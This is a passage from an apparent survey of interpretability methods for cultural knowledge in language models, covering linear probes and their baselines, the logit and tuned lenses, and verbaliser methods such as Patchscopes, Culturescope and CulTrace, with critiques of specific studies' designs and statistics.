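*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial, since the best strategy is to memorise the tags of seen words and guess the most frequent tag for unseen ones. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, called selectivity, it was the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had ranked it as the most selective. This is because control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. If those states clearly encode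 the word's identity, a control task is easy for almost any probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the states. A memorised table takes more bits to write down than a simple rule, so this measure penalises memorisation directly. The paper reports that using it removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity. Studies of culture have mostly measured accuracy.

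### Comparing the probe with the text itself

For longer passages, the surface baseline is usually a classifier that takes words rather than letters as input. Hewitt and Liang instead used an untrained network. Linear probes on its states reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so most of the raw accuracy did not depend on what ELMo had learned about context.

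Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used a word baseline, shuffled labels and a test across topics. They had Gemma-3-4b-it write 270 introductions to research articles, using 45 prompt templates with six personas each. The personas were British or Chinese, and within each nationality a student or a postdoc from English-medium or Chinese-medium teaching. At each of 35 layers, they averaged the hidden states of the generated tokens into one vector of 2,560 numbers per text and trained a logistic regression to tell British from Chinese personas.

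Jackson and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on 216 texts and tested the probe once on the other 54. The best layer was 18, a depth of 0.51, with a cross-validated accuracy of 96.8%. The probe made no mistakes on the test texts, but a probe with a true accuracy of 94.6% would also get all 54 right one time in twenty. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 49.9% over 100 rounds. They report the difference between this and the cross-validated accuracy, 0.469, as selectivity. Because they shuffled the labels text by text, it measures how far accuracy is above chance, not the probe's resistance to memorising.

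The word baseline used the frequencies of single words and word pairs and scored 37.1% in cross-validation and 46.3% on the test texts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the probe detects something that isn't evident from the words. But with two equally common labels, 37.1% is worse than guessing, probably because of how the corpus was designed. Each template produced three British and three Chinese texts on one topic. When a British text is held out, the training set tends to contain more Chinese than British texts on its topic, so a classifier that relies on topic words tends to choose the wrong label. Keeping all six texts from a template on the same side of the split would remove this effect. Without that change, the fairer comparison is with 50%, which the probe still beats by a wide margin.

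The results for the persona's role show why a probe needs a majority baseline even when it is also compared with probes trained on shuffled labels. Students made up a third of the personas and postdocs the rest, so always guessing "postdoc" gives 66.7% accuracy. The shuffled probes averaged only 57.5%, because they sometimes guessed "student". The real probe scored 94.0%, which is 36.5 points above the shuffled probes but only 27.3 above the majority baseline.

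To test whether the probe depended on the topic, Jackson and colleagues trained it on one of three families of templates and tested it on another. Two families dealt with language teaching and academic practice in engineering, and the third with ethics, social theory and political economy. Accuracy exceeded 84.4% in five of the six combinations, with a high of 93.3%. It was 58.9% in the sixth, where they trained the probe on a teaching family and tested it on the theory family.

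Even with all of these controls, the probe may detect the word "British" in the instructions rather than a British way of writing, because the prompt states the persona's nationality and the generated tokens can attend to the prompt. Testing across topics doesn't rule this out because all 45 templates use the same six personas, and the word baseline doesn't either because it uses only the finished text. A researcher could check by deleting the persona, running the finished text through the model again and applying the probe to the new states.

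Jackson and colleagues' analysis of the output makes this shortcut more plausible. Across the full texts, they found no significant difference between the nationalities in sentence structure or hedging, which appeared in 6.6% of the British sentences and 8.3% of the Chinese ones. They see this as "culturally hollow writing", in which the model represents cultural differences that its prose does not show. The result would also fit a model that encodes its instructions but writes much the same text for both personas. They acknowledge that they did not intervene on the hidden states, so they can't say whether the model used the information in them.

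### Reading the curve

Khanuja and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Gemma-2-9B to predict which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, after deleting country and place names. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each country and then averages over the countries, so each counts equally. The probe at layer 40 of 42 scored highest, at 53.2%. Every layer exceeded 30%, and chance is 4.5%.

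Because the curve is this high from the start, it doesn't show which layers contribute cultural knowledge. In the first layers, giveaway words such as "gelato" are enough for the probe to identify some of the countries. A word classifier trained on the same statements would show how much of the 30% comes from vocabulary. The residual stream also carries earlier output forward, so the probe could score high at layer 30 even if that layer contributed nothing.

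The rise towards the later layers shows that the countries become easier to separate. Because the rise is gradual, Khanuja and colleagues reasonably concluded that cultural information is spread across the network, and they then intervened at all layers instead of picking one. Many of the probe's mistakes at layer 40 were between neighbouring or culturally related countries, as one would expect if it had picked up more than isolated giveaway words.

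When a probe's accuracy levels off near its maximum, a few items decide which layer scores highest. In *GYROval*, one scenario is worth 1.7 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's probe peaked at layer 3 on one axis and layer 27 on the other, with 41 and 43 of 60 scenarios right. The two axes may really differ, but with scores this modest, the peaks could also be erratic. Jackson and colleagues report a spread of 3.1 points around their 96.8%, so any layer whose accuracy is within a few points of layer 18's is a candidate for the peak. Their separate analysis of short passages found the largest gap between British and Chinese scores at layer 10. A range of layers, such as all those within one standard error of the best, is a more honest summary than a single layer.

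Reporting the best of many layers also inflates the score. On 60 test items split evenly between two labels, the accuracy of a probe with no information varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The best of 36 such probes will average about 64% if they are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so there are fewer independent attempts, but even ten would give about 60%. Didenko and colleagues state that they chose the peak layer on the same folds they used to report its accuracy. Qwen3-8B's 68.3% is therefore closer to chance than its 51.7% baseline suggests, while T-lite's 93.3% remains well above chance.

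The simplest protection is to choose the layer on different data from the data used to score it. Jackson and colleagues did this with their 54 held-out texts, and Arif and colleagues chose the layers for their three models in an exploratory run on separate records. When there are too few items to set any aside, researchers can use nested cross-validation, choosing the layer within each training portion and scoring it on the portion left out. A researcher who has already picked the best layer can still correct the comparison with shuffled labels by also picking the best layer in each round of shuffling.

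### The case for a linear readout

The best argument for using a linear probe, even though a more powerful classifier would usually score higher, is that it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, as each attention head and feed-forward neuron does in its first step. If a probe can separate Finnish from Egyptian names at layer 15, a single neuron in layer 16 could in principle do so too. If only a large nonlinear classifier can separate them, later layers would have to do similar computation before they could use the distinction.

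Probes need some restriction like this because, as Hewitt and Liang note, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from states that preserve the input. Such a probe could predict culture from the first layer simply because the words are there. In their experiments, linear probes were also the most selective, and they lost almost no accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

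Because the probe is linear, a low score doesn't show that the information is absent. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for a simpler probe comparable to a linear one. The simpler probe missed some of what ELMo represented about sentence structure, and a linear probe could also miss cultural distinctions that depend on a combination of cues.

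A high probe score shows only that later layers could detect the distinction with one weighted sum. There may be no neuron in layer 16 with weights like the probe's.

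## Applying the logit lens to cultural questions

Unlike a linear probe, the logit lens needs no labelled examples or training, because it reuses the model's own unembedding. It also returns words, whereas a probe can only return one of the labels it was trained on. For the cafeteria question, a researcher can apply the lens after every layer at the last token of the prompt and see where "injera" begins to outrank other foods.

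### From a hidden state to a ranked list of words

Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, describes a toolkit that applies the lens to models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, and writes the method in one line:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the normalised state.

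*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) starts from the fact that a model computes its output scores from the hidden state h_ℓ at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so its reading at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B is the output the model would produce if layers 16 to 32 added nothing.

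Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary and hidden states of two numbers. After layer 15, the state at the last token of the cafeteria question is (1, 7). The next 15 layers add (6, −6), so the state after layer 30 is (7, 1). Llama models normalise a state by dividing it by its root mean square and applying learned scale factors, which this example leaves out. The root mean square is 5 for both states, so the normalised states are (0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2).

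| Word | Row in the unembedding | Score, layer 15 | Probability, layer 15 | Score, layer 30 | Probability, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| injera | (3, 0) | 0.6 | 8% | 4.2 | 91% |
| ugali | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 21% | 1.6 | 7% |
| pizza | (0, 2) | 2.8 | 71% | 0.4 | 2% |

The top word changes from "pizza" to "injera". To do the same with a real vocabulary, a researcher chooses a token position, projects the state after each layer onto the vocabulary, and records the target token's probability or rank. The *onset layer* is the first layer at which that value passes a chosen threshold.

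The threshold can change the onset layer considerably. With a threshold of 5%, "injera" appears by layer 15. With 10%, it appears after layer 15, and requiring the top rank makes it later still. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, count a word fragment only if it is the top token and its probability exceeds 10%. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also uses 10%, but applies it after adding up the probabilities of synonyms, to reduce false matches.

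The second of these studies also writes the formula without the normalisation. In the example, leaving it out would raise the probability of "pizza" at layer 15 from 71% to 99.8% but keep the three words in the same order. Probabilities from two implementations are therefore hard to compare, and ranks are usually safer. Chelombitko and colleagues, who recorded lens onsets in 18 models, treat their readings as a relative ordering, not as calibrated probabilities.

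### Empty layers, echoes and split names

Training adjusts the last layer's states so that the unembedding turns them into good predictions. It doesn't do this directly for earlier states, so their readings can carry almost no information. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models from 2023, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the readings had an entropy of about 14 bits. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and a perfectly even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give 15 bits.

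Adding a third number to the toy states shows how this can happen. Suppose the third number is zero for every word, and the state after an early layer is (1, 7, 50). Its root mean square is about 29, so the normalisation shrinks the 1 and the 7 to about 0.03 and 0.24, and the probabilities flatten to 40% for "pizza", 33% for "ugali" and 27% for "injera". The 50 favours no word, but it could encode the country, and later layers could use it. Wendler and colleagues found that most of a real middle-layer state lies in directions like this, which have little effect on the next-token scores.

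If the logit lens shows no sign of a culture at layer 5, that is only weak evidence that the model does not yet represent it. Khanuja and colleagues' probes, for example, distinguished countries better than chance from the first layer of Gemma-2-9B onward. The top word is also a poor guide to what the model relies on. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

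In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older open models, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A researcher who read the cafeteria question at the word "Ethiopia" could see "Ethiopia" on top and mistake this repetition for recognition. The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model. If "Japan" appears at layer 12 for a question about Ethiopia, the researcher should check whether it also appears there for questions about arithmetic.

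Cultural names cause a further problem because tokenizers split most of them. The lens predicts one token, so a test for "Ilmarinen" only tests for its first piece. If that piece is "Il", a rise in its probability at layer 20 might come from "Illinois". Wendler and colleagues avoided this in Chinese by limiting their test to single-token words, but only 55% of their words were single tokens in French, 43% in German and 13% in Russian. The share is probably even lower for gods, dishes and festivals from smaller traditions.

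Researchers have two ways of scoring a name that is split into several tokens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, add up the probabilities of every token that could begin the answer. This covers alternative ways of splitting the name, but it also counts short tokens that begin many other words. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, feed the correct tokens back into the model one at a time, read each next token with the lens at the same layer, and multiply the probabilities. The product rules out "Illinois", but it tends to shrink as the number of tokens grows. A name with six tokens can score lower than a name with two even if the model is equally likely to produce either. Comparing names with the same number of tokens reduces this problem.

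In some scripts, the first piece is not a whole character. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the expected Chinese answer is 准备 ("preparation"), and Llama-2's tokenizer begins it with a single byte that also begins about 4,000 other characters. Gurgurov and colleagues report that newer tokenizers such as Llama-3's also split Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into bytes, which breaks up the lens's output. They used the older Llama-2-13B for their main illustration because its tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole.

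A chat model may also be about to start its reply with a stock phrase, like the "Here" that hid the names in Qwen's readings. Wendler et al. and Zhong et al. prevented this with prompts that show a few solved examples and then stop at an opening quotation mark, so that the next token has to begin the answer.

### Learning a translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues proposed the *tuned lens* to make early and middle layers readable. It transforms each hidden state before normalising it:

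p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. A model can represent the same feature differently at different depths, so the matrix A_ℓ maps a state from layer ℓ into the form of the final layer's states. Together, A_ℓ and b_ℓ make up the *translator* for that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such matrix would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million.

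To train a translator, researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the tuned lens's output is as close as possible to the model's final output at the same position. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models they tested, and that it removed most of the bias in GPT-Neo. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. Researchers studying a chat model could therefore often use a lens trained on its base model.

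The tuned lens avoids one weakness of linear probes. Its translator is trained to imitate the model's output rather than to predict labels chosen by people, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues also removed the hidden-state directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

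The tuned lens trains its translators to imitate the model's final output, so they can learn to predict an answer that the model has not yet retrieved. Suppose a state at layer 8 encodes only that the question is about food in Ethiopia. If the model usually ends such texts with "injera", the translator could learn this association and show "injera" at layer 8. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason. They were testing whether Llama-2 passes through English on the way to a Chinese answer, and a translator that learns to output Chinese would "optimize away" the evidence. Bayazit and colleagues later found that the tuned lens did shift probability towards the language of the task, and they suspect that part of this shift comes from the lens's training.

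The text used to fit a lens also affects the words it returns. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the language of the fitting text. They mainly used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a sample of text how changes in a middle-layer state carry through to the final layer. For a Chinese question about the capital of the United Kingdom, they read the same state at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B with two such lenses. The lens fitted on English text returned "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text returned 伦敦, Chinese for London.

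In Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed on the top token for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, whereas two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed for 1% to 10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, lenses of a type closely related to the tuned lens disagreed for up to 94% of prompts. A lens fitted mostly on English web text could therefore favour the words that such text uses for a custom. Researchers can guard against this by fitting lenses on at least two languages and relying on the results they share.

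### English words in the middle layers

Researchers first applied the lens to a question close to culture when they asked whether multilingual models work internally in English. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English, yet the model can answer in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur". At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct Chinese word, 花, with that of its English equivalent, "flower".

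In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, the English word led from about layer 41 to layer 70. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer state in Llama-2 had little effect on the next-token scores. They proposed that the state represents a concept, such as "flower", along with other information, such as the target language. In their account, the English word ranks highest because its row in the unembedding lies closest to the concept, a result of the large amount of English training text. They interpreted this as an internal language of concepts biased towards English, not as translation into English and back.

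*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extends the analysis from single words to open-ended text. The researchers had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the logit lens readings. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words such as "the" and "of" rarely did in Llama and Aya. Part of the Dutch count is ambiguous because some words, such as "water", are the same in both languages.

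Schut and colleagues also added vectors to the hidden states to push the text towards a topic, such as animals. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than vectors built from sentences in the output language. They argue that this contradicts a shared concept space, in which vectors from every language should work equally well. But English vectors would also work best if the concepts were biased towards English, so the result fits Wendler and colleagues' account better than Schut and colleagues suggest.

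Training text seems to determine which language appears in the middle layers. Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2 with two models specialised in Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English. When the models had to fill a gap in a Japanese sentence, Llama-2's middle layers showed English words, Swallow's showed a mixture of both languages, and LLM-jp-3's showed mostly Japanese words. When the models had to translate the French word "préparation" into Chinese, Llama-2 showed the English fragment "prepar" and LLM-jp-3 showed the Japanese word 準備, although the task did not involve Japanese.

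How much English a researcher finds also depends on the method. Bayazit and colleagues read the same hidden states with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a method that uses no vocabulary at all. The third groups the states at a layer by the language of the text that produced them, then finds the group that a new state most resembles. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave the most probability to English, while the other two favoured the question's own language. The gap between the logit lens and the grouping method was largest in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Because nobody knows the true internal language of a state, or whether it has one, this comparison can't show which method is right.

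### Questions on which cultures conflict

These studies mostly used words such as "flower", which mean the same thing in every country. Zhong and colleagues also tested questions whose answers depend on the country. They wrote 49 of them by hand, on topics such as the highest mountain and the official language. Each question has five versions, which ask about the United States in English, Japan in Japanese, China in Chinese, France in French and Saudi Arabia in Arabic.

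For Japanese, the researchers first asked a Japanese-specialised model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, naming the country each time, and recorded the two answers as references. They then replaced the country's name with "our country" (本国 in Japanese) and asked again. They used the logit lens to track the probability of both reference answers at each layer from the 15th on in the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens.

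When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 gave the American answer the higher probability through most of the middle layers and moved towards the Japanese answer only near the end. Swallow and LLM-jp favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers onward. When the question was in English, all three models favoured the American answer. For Chinese, French and Arabic, Llama-2 again began with American answers, but the specialised models did not when the question was in their own language.

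In some cases, Llama-2's later layers did not correct a wrong answer. For a Japanese question about the official language of "our country", the layers first showed tokens for English, then for Japanese, and the final answer was 英語 ("English"). For a question about Japan's longest river, the middle layers pointed to the Mississippi, and the final answer was still wrong.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the specialised models give more fitting answers because they can reason directly in Japanese. The training data offers a simpler explanation. Both models were trained on far more Japanese text than Llama-2, and in that text "our country" nearly always means Japan. They may have learned this association regardless of which language their middle layers favour.

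The English-language result also shows that a model's default isn't fixed. LLM-jp favoured Japan when asked in Japanese and the United States when asked in English. The language was the only cue to the country, so the experiment measures how strongly each model treats language as a sign of nationality. *Language over Content* (2025) traced the paths that questions take through a model and also found an influence of language. The paths overlapped more for questions about different countries in similar languages than for questions about the same country in different languages.

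Language is a limited cue to country, since an Egyptian who asks about "our country" in Arabic does not mean Saudi Arabia. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one country per language and that 49 questions is a small sample. The reference answers also come from a model rather than a checked answer key, so some may be wrong.

### Latin letters that are not English

Latin letters in a logit lens reading may spell a word from a language other than English. Gurgurov and colleagues asked models to transliterate words, or write them in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, its middle and upper layers showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on 130 Malayalam words and five target scripts, including Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic, and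 found such fragments in the last ten layers for every script.

The same study suggests that a model can change the script of its answers without changing their meaning. Adding one vector per layer to the hidden states made Llama-3.1-8B answer Hindi questions in Latin letters, while the content stayed largely the same. The vectors came from Hindi and Arabic texts, but they also switched answers in languages such as Russian and Greek to Latin letters.

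This matters for cultural names because many are transliterated into English. "Injera" is an Amharic word in Latin letters. If the cafeteria question is in Amharic and the lens shows "inj" at layer 20, the reading could come from the English loanword or from a romanised form of the Amharic word, though the content is Ethiopian in both cases.

Other scripts are ambiguous too. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, classifies tokens only as English or non-English because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. A character such as 山 ("mountain") at a middle layer therefore can't show whether the model is closer to Japan or to China.

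### English culture or the nearest word

An English word at a middle layer could mean that the model is drawing on the culture of an English-speaking country. It could also mean only that an English token's row lies closest to the state. For "flower", the two possibilities look the same, since a flower is a flower in China too. They come apart on Zhong and colleagues' questions, for example the one about the highest mountain, which has four relevant answers:

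| | Japan's mountain | The United States' mountain |
|---|---|---|
| In Japanese | 富士山 | マッキンリー |
| In English | Mount Fuji | Mount McKinley |

Zhong and colleagues tracked only the Japanese answer in Japanese and the American answer in English, so language and culture vary together. If the middle layers were only closer to English tokens, "Mount Fuji" would rise in probability before 富士山, and both the English and Japanese names for McKinley would stay low. If the middle layers held American content, both names for McKinley would rise. Tracking all four answers would separate these possibilities with little extra work, although the names differ in how many tokens they have.

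There is good evidence that much of the English in these readings reflects language rather than culture. The Japanese word that appears when LLM-jp translates from French to Chinese can't reflect anything about Japan. He et al. broke down the scores for "London" and 伦敦 and found that the same component contributed most to both, so the two lenses were showing much the same content from the state in different languages. On prompts where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token, the same component contributed most to both tokens in 44% of the readings in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

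*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) also supports this reading with an intervention experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that the model translated well into English but badly into another language, and copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the English run into the other run, one layer at a time. Starting at layers 15 to 16, this switched most outputs to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. A state from the same sentence did better than one from an unrelated sentence only from layer 17 on. The signal for English therefore appeared in earlier layers than the sentence's content and did not depend on it. But a translation prompt supplies the content, so the experiment can't show what a model defaults to when a question doesn't specify a country.

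The cultural questions are the best evidence that English words sometimes carry American content. "Mississippi" is not a translation of any Japanese river, so it can't just be the nearest English word for the right answer. Llama-2's answer 英語 ("English") also shows that the error can persist after the switch to Japanese, although that question is an awkward test, since a general signal for English could raise the probability of the word "English".

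The lens might return "Mississippi" at a middle layer even if the model has not defaulted to the United States. The state might encode "longest river" in directions that the unembedding reads and "Japan" in directions that it doesn't, like the third number in the toy example. The lens would then return the river that English text mentions most, even though the state already encodes the country. A linear probe trained to predict the country from the same state could test for this. If the probe predicted Japan at a layer where the lens returned "Mississippi", the lens would be showing an association with rivers, and the model would not yet have defaulted to the United States.

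## Having a language model describe each layer in words

The logit lens returns single tokens, so it can show "Mississippi" but not "a river in the wrong country". A linear probe can return only the labels that a researcher listed in advance. Both limits matter for cultural knowledge, because tokenizers split many of the most important names and nobody can list everything a model might associate with Greece. To avoid them, *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a verbaliser, a language model that describes in ordinary words what a hidden state contains. The main dispute about the method is whether the descriptions come from the hidden state or from what the verbaliser learned in training.

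### Patching a state into a second prompt

The technique goes back to *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework that runs a language model twice. In the first run, the model processes an ordinary prompt and the researcher saves one hidden state, for example the state at the last token of the cafeteria question after layer 15. In the second run, the model processes an *inspection prompt*, designed to elicit a description of a placeholder such as "x". At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one. The remaining layers process the saved state as if it had arisen there, and the model writes a continuation.

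For each run, the researcher chooses a prompt, a token position, a model and a layer. The logit lens is the case where the saved state goes in after the last layer, so only the normalisation and unembedding act on it. If the two runs use different models, the researcher has to learn a mapping between their hidden states, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) did for Llama and Ministral.

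Training does not prepare a model for a layer-15 state inserted into the middle of an unrelated prompt, so the output depends heavily on the inspection prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an attempt to recover the topics of scientific abstracts in this way from a small Qwen model. When the inspection prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced an abstract for the model to continue recovered some of the topic, but 100 of the 500 outputs became repetitive.

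### Culturescope and its flattening score

Yu and colleagues built their first method, Culturescope, on this framework and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their opening example, the model answers "Zakynthos", a Greek island, when asked for a popular holiday spot within Greece. At each layer, Culturescope adds up the hidden states of only the nouns and verbs in the answer, so an answer of any length becomes one vector.

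This vector replaces the placeholder's state in the inspection prompt, at the layer the vector came from. The prompt is a request for associated words, followed by examples. Syria is paired with Oman, Jordan and other West Asian names, Leonardo DiCaprio with film actors, and Samsung with phones, televisions and South Korea. The model then continues with words it associates with the patched vector. A small sentence-comparison model scores each word's similarity to the question, and Yu and colleagues keep the words scoring above 0.3.

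The vector comes from an answer the model has already written, so the list contains associations with "Zakynthos" but not necessarily the steps that led to that answer. The filter favours words that resemble the question, which names Greece, so it may remove the stray foreign associations that researchers studying bias are looking for. The examples in the prompt may also push the output towards West Asia, the United States and South Korea.

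To check the method, Yu and colleagues gave the decoded words back to each model as hints. On BLEnD, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.6%, and the other two models gained 2.5 and 4.3 percentage points. Hints from CANDLE made all three models worse, but they were a weak comparison because they consisted of 20 concepts sampled for each country without regard to the question's topic. On CAMeL-2, where a model has to pick out a name from a post on Arabic-language Twitter, the decoded words lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.3% to 65.2% and hardly changed the others'. The gain on BLEnD shows that the words are relevant to the questions, but it doesn't show that the models used them the first time, because giving a model associations with its own first answer partly amounts to giving it a second attempt.

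Yu and colleagues then used the decoded words to measure *cultural flattening*, in which a model represents one country through what it has learned about another. They pooled the words from all questions about a country, weighted each word by its average similarity score times the logarithm of one plus its number of occurrences, and scaled the weights so that each country's add up to 1. The flattening score from country A to country B is the total weight of A's words that also occur for B, excluding words that occur for every country in the study.

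Suppose the decoded words for Ethiopia and the United States, two of the 14 countries, have these weights:

| Decoded word | Weight for Ethiopia | Weight for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| injera | 0.4 | none |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| football | 0.2 | none |
| hamburger | none | 0.5 |
| baseball | none | 0.3 |
| family | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If "family" occurs for all 14 countries, it drops out, and "coffee" is the only shared word left. The score from Ethiopia to the United States is then 0.3, and the score in the other direction is 0.1. Yu and colleagues would interpret the higher score as a sign that the model may have learned to represent Ethiopia through American culture. But coffee comes from Ethiopia, and the score measures overlap. It is higher from Ethiopia only because "coffee" makes up more of Ethiopia's list.

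The score also ignores how often a word occurs for the second country. If "injera" appeared in the output for a single American question, the score from Ethiopia to the United States would rise from 0.3 to 0.7. A country with a long and varied list of words will therefore look like a source of flattening for many others. With Llama on BLEnD, Iran, the United States and China stood out in this way. That may reflect their influence on the model, but the length of their lists could produce the same pattern.

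### LatentQA and CulTrace

In 2026 Yu and colleagues revised the paper and replaced Culturescope with CulTrace, which trains its verbalisers with LatentQA, a method Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a commercial language model first writes a *control prompt*, which gives the model under study some attribute, and questions and answers about that attribute. For example, a control prompt might tell an assistant to be formal, and the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" The researcher runs the control prompt through the model under study, saves the hidden states, and inserts them with the question into the verbaliser, which is normally a copy of the same model. Training adjusts the verbaliser until it gives the prepared answer.

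Training the verbaliser makes a large difference. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on English texts of up to 64 tokens. Each method received only the last token's hidden state from Llama-3.1-8B and answered one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. The untrained Patchscopes approach scored 0.027 out of 1 at its best layer, while LatentQA, with a verbaliser that Zhao and colleagues retrained on their own data, scored 0.475. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model, so results from one LatentQA verbaliser may not carry over to another.

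CulTrace trains a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, for every layer it reads. It covers Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), a four-billion-parameter Gemma model (34) and Ministral-8B (36), so it trains 102 adapters. For each question, CulTrace inserts the hidden states from one layer into the verbaliser with that layer's adapter and asks, "What is the assistant thinking about?" The verbaliser replies with a sentence. Repeating this at every layer produces a trace of 32 to 36 sentences per question. The questions cover ten cultures in each of the two datasets.

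To count what appears in the traces, Yu and colleagues had another language model label every sentence by which culture it names, whether it mentions the topic area, and whether it gives an answer. A sentence about the significance of some dish, for instance, gets the topic label and an "unspecified" culture. The model labels sentences with none of this content "reflection" if they evaluate the reasoning behind a specific answer, "syntax" if they are about the format of the task or the reply, and "junk" otherwise. People can check whether the model understood a sentence correctly, but this doesn't show whether the sentence describes the hidden state correctly.

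In Llama-3.1-8B, the target culture first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for questions about China (relative depth 0.40) and at layer 21.9 for questions about Algeria (0.68). Averaged over layers, accuracy in naming the right culture was 0.531 for Spain and 0.069 for Algeria.

Every layer has its own adapter, so a difference between the descriptions of layers 12 and 13 may come from the adapters as well as the hidden states. Verbalisers also work better at some depths than others, even on text unrelated to culture. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, LatentQA did best at layer 27 of Llama's 32. The verbaliser may therefore cause part of the delay before a culture appears, which also makes the order of topics in a trace weak evidence for stages of processing. Adapter quality alone can't explain the gap between China and Algeria, because the same 32 adapters read both, but an adapter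 may also be more likely to produce "China" than "Algeria".

### What the controls rule out

A verbaliser trained on language could ignore the hidden state and write something plausible about food and festivals. Yu and colleagues tested for this by replacing real hidden states with noise, and by patching in states from science questions. They found that the patched state affects the description.

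Yu and colleagues' published trace of Gemma answering one science question also gives an idea of how accurate the descriptions are. The question asks for the most effective way to control a mosquito population, given how populations grow, and Gemma chose "increase the mortality rate". The following table paraphrases the descriptions at some of the 34 layers, numbered 0 to 33.

| Layer | What the description mentions |
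|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing the option that best fits the situation |
| 13 | Thermodynamics and the conservation of energy |
| 16 | The most effective strategy for reducing the population |
| 28 | Limiting the number of offspring |
| 29 | Population control of invasive species |
| 32 | The answer "None", because growth is exponential |
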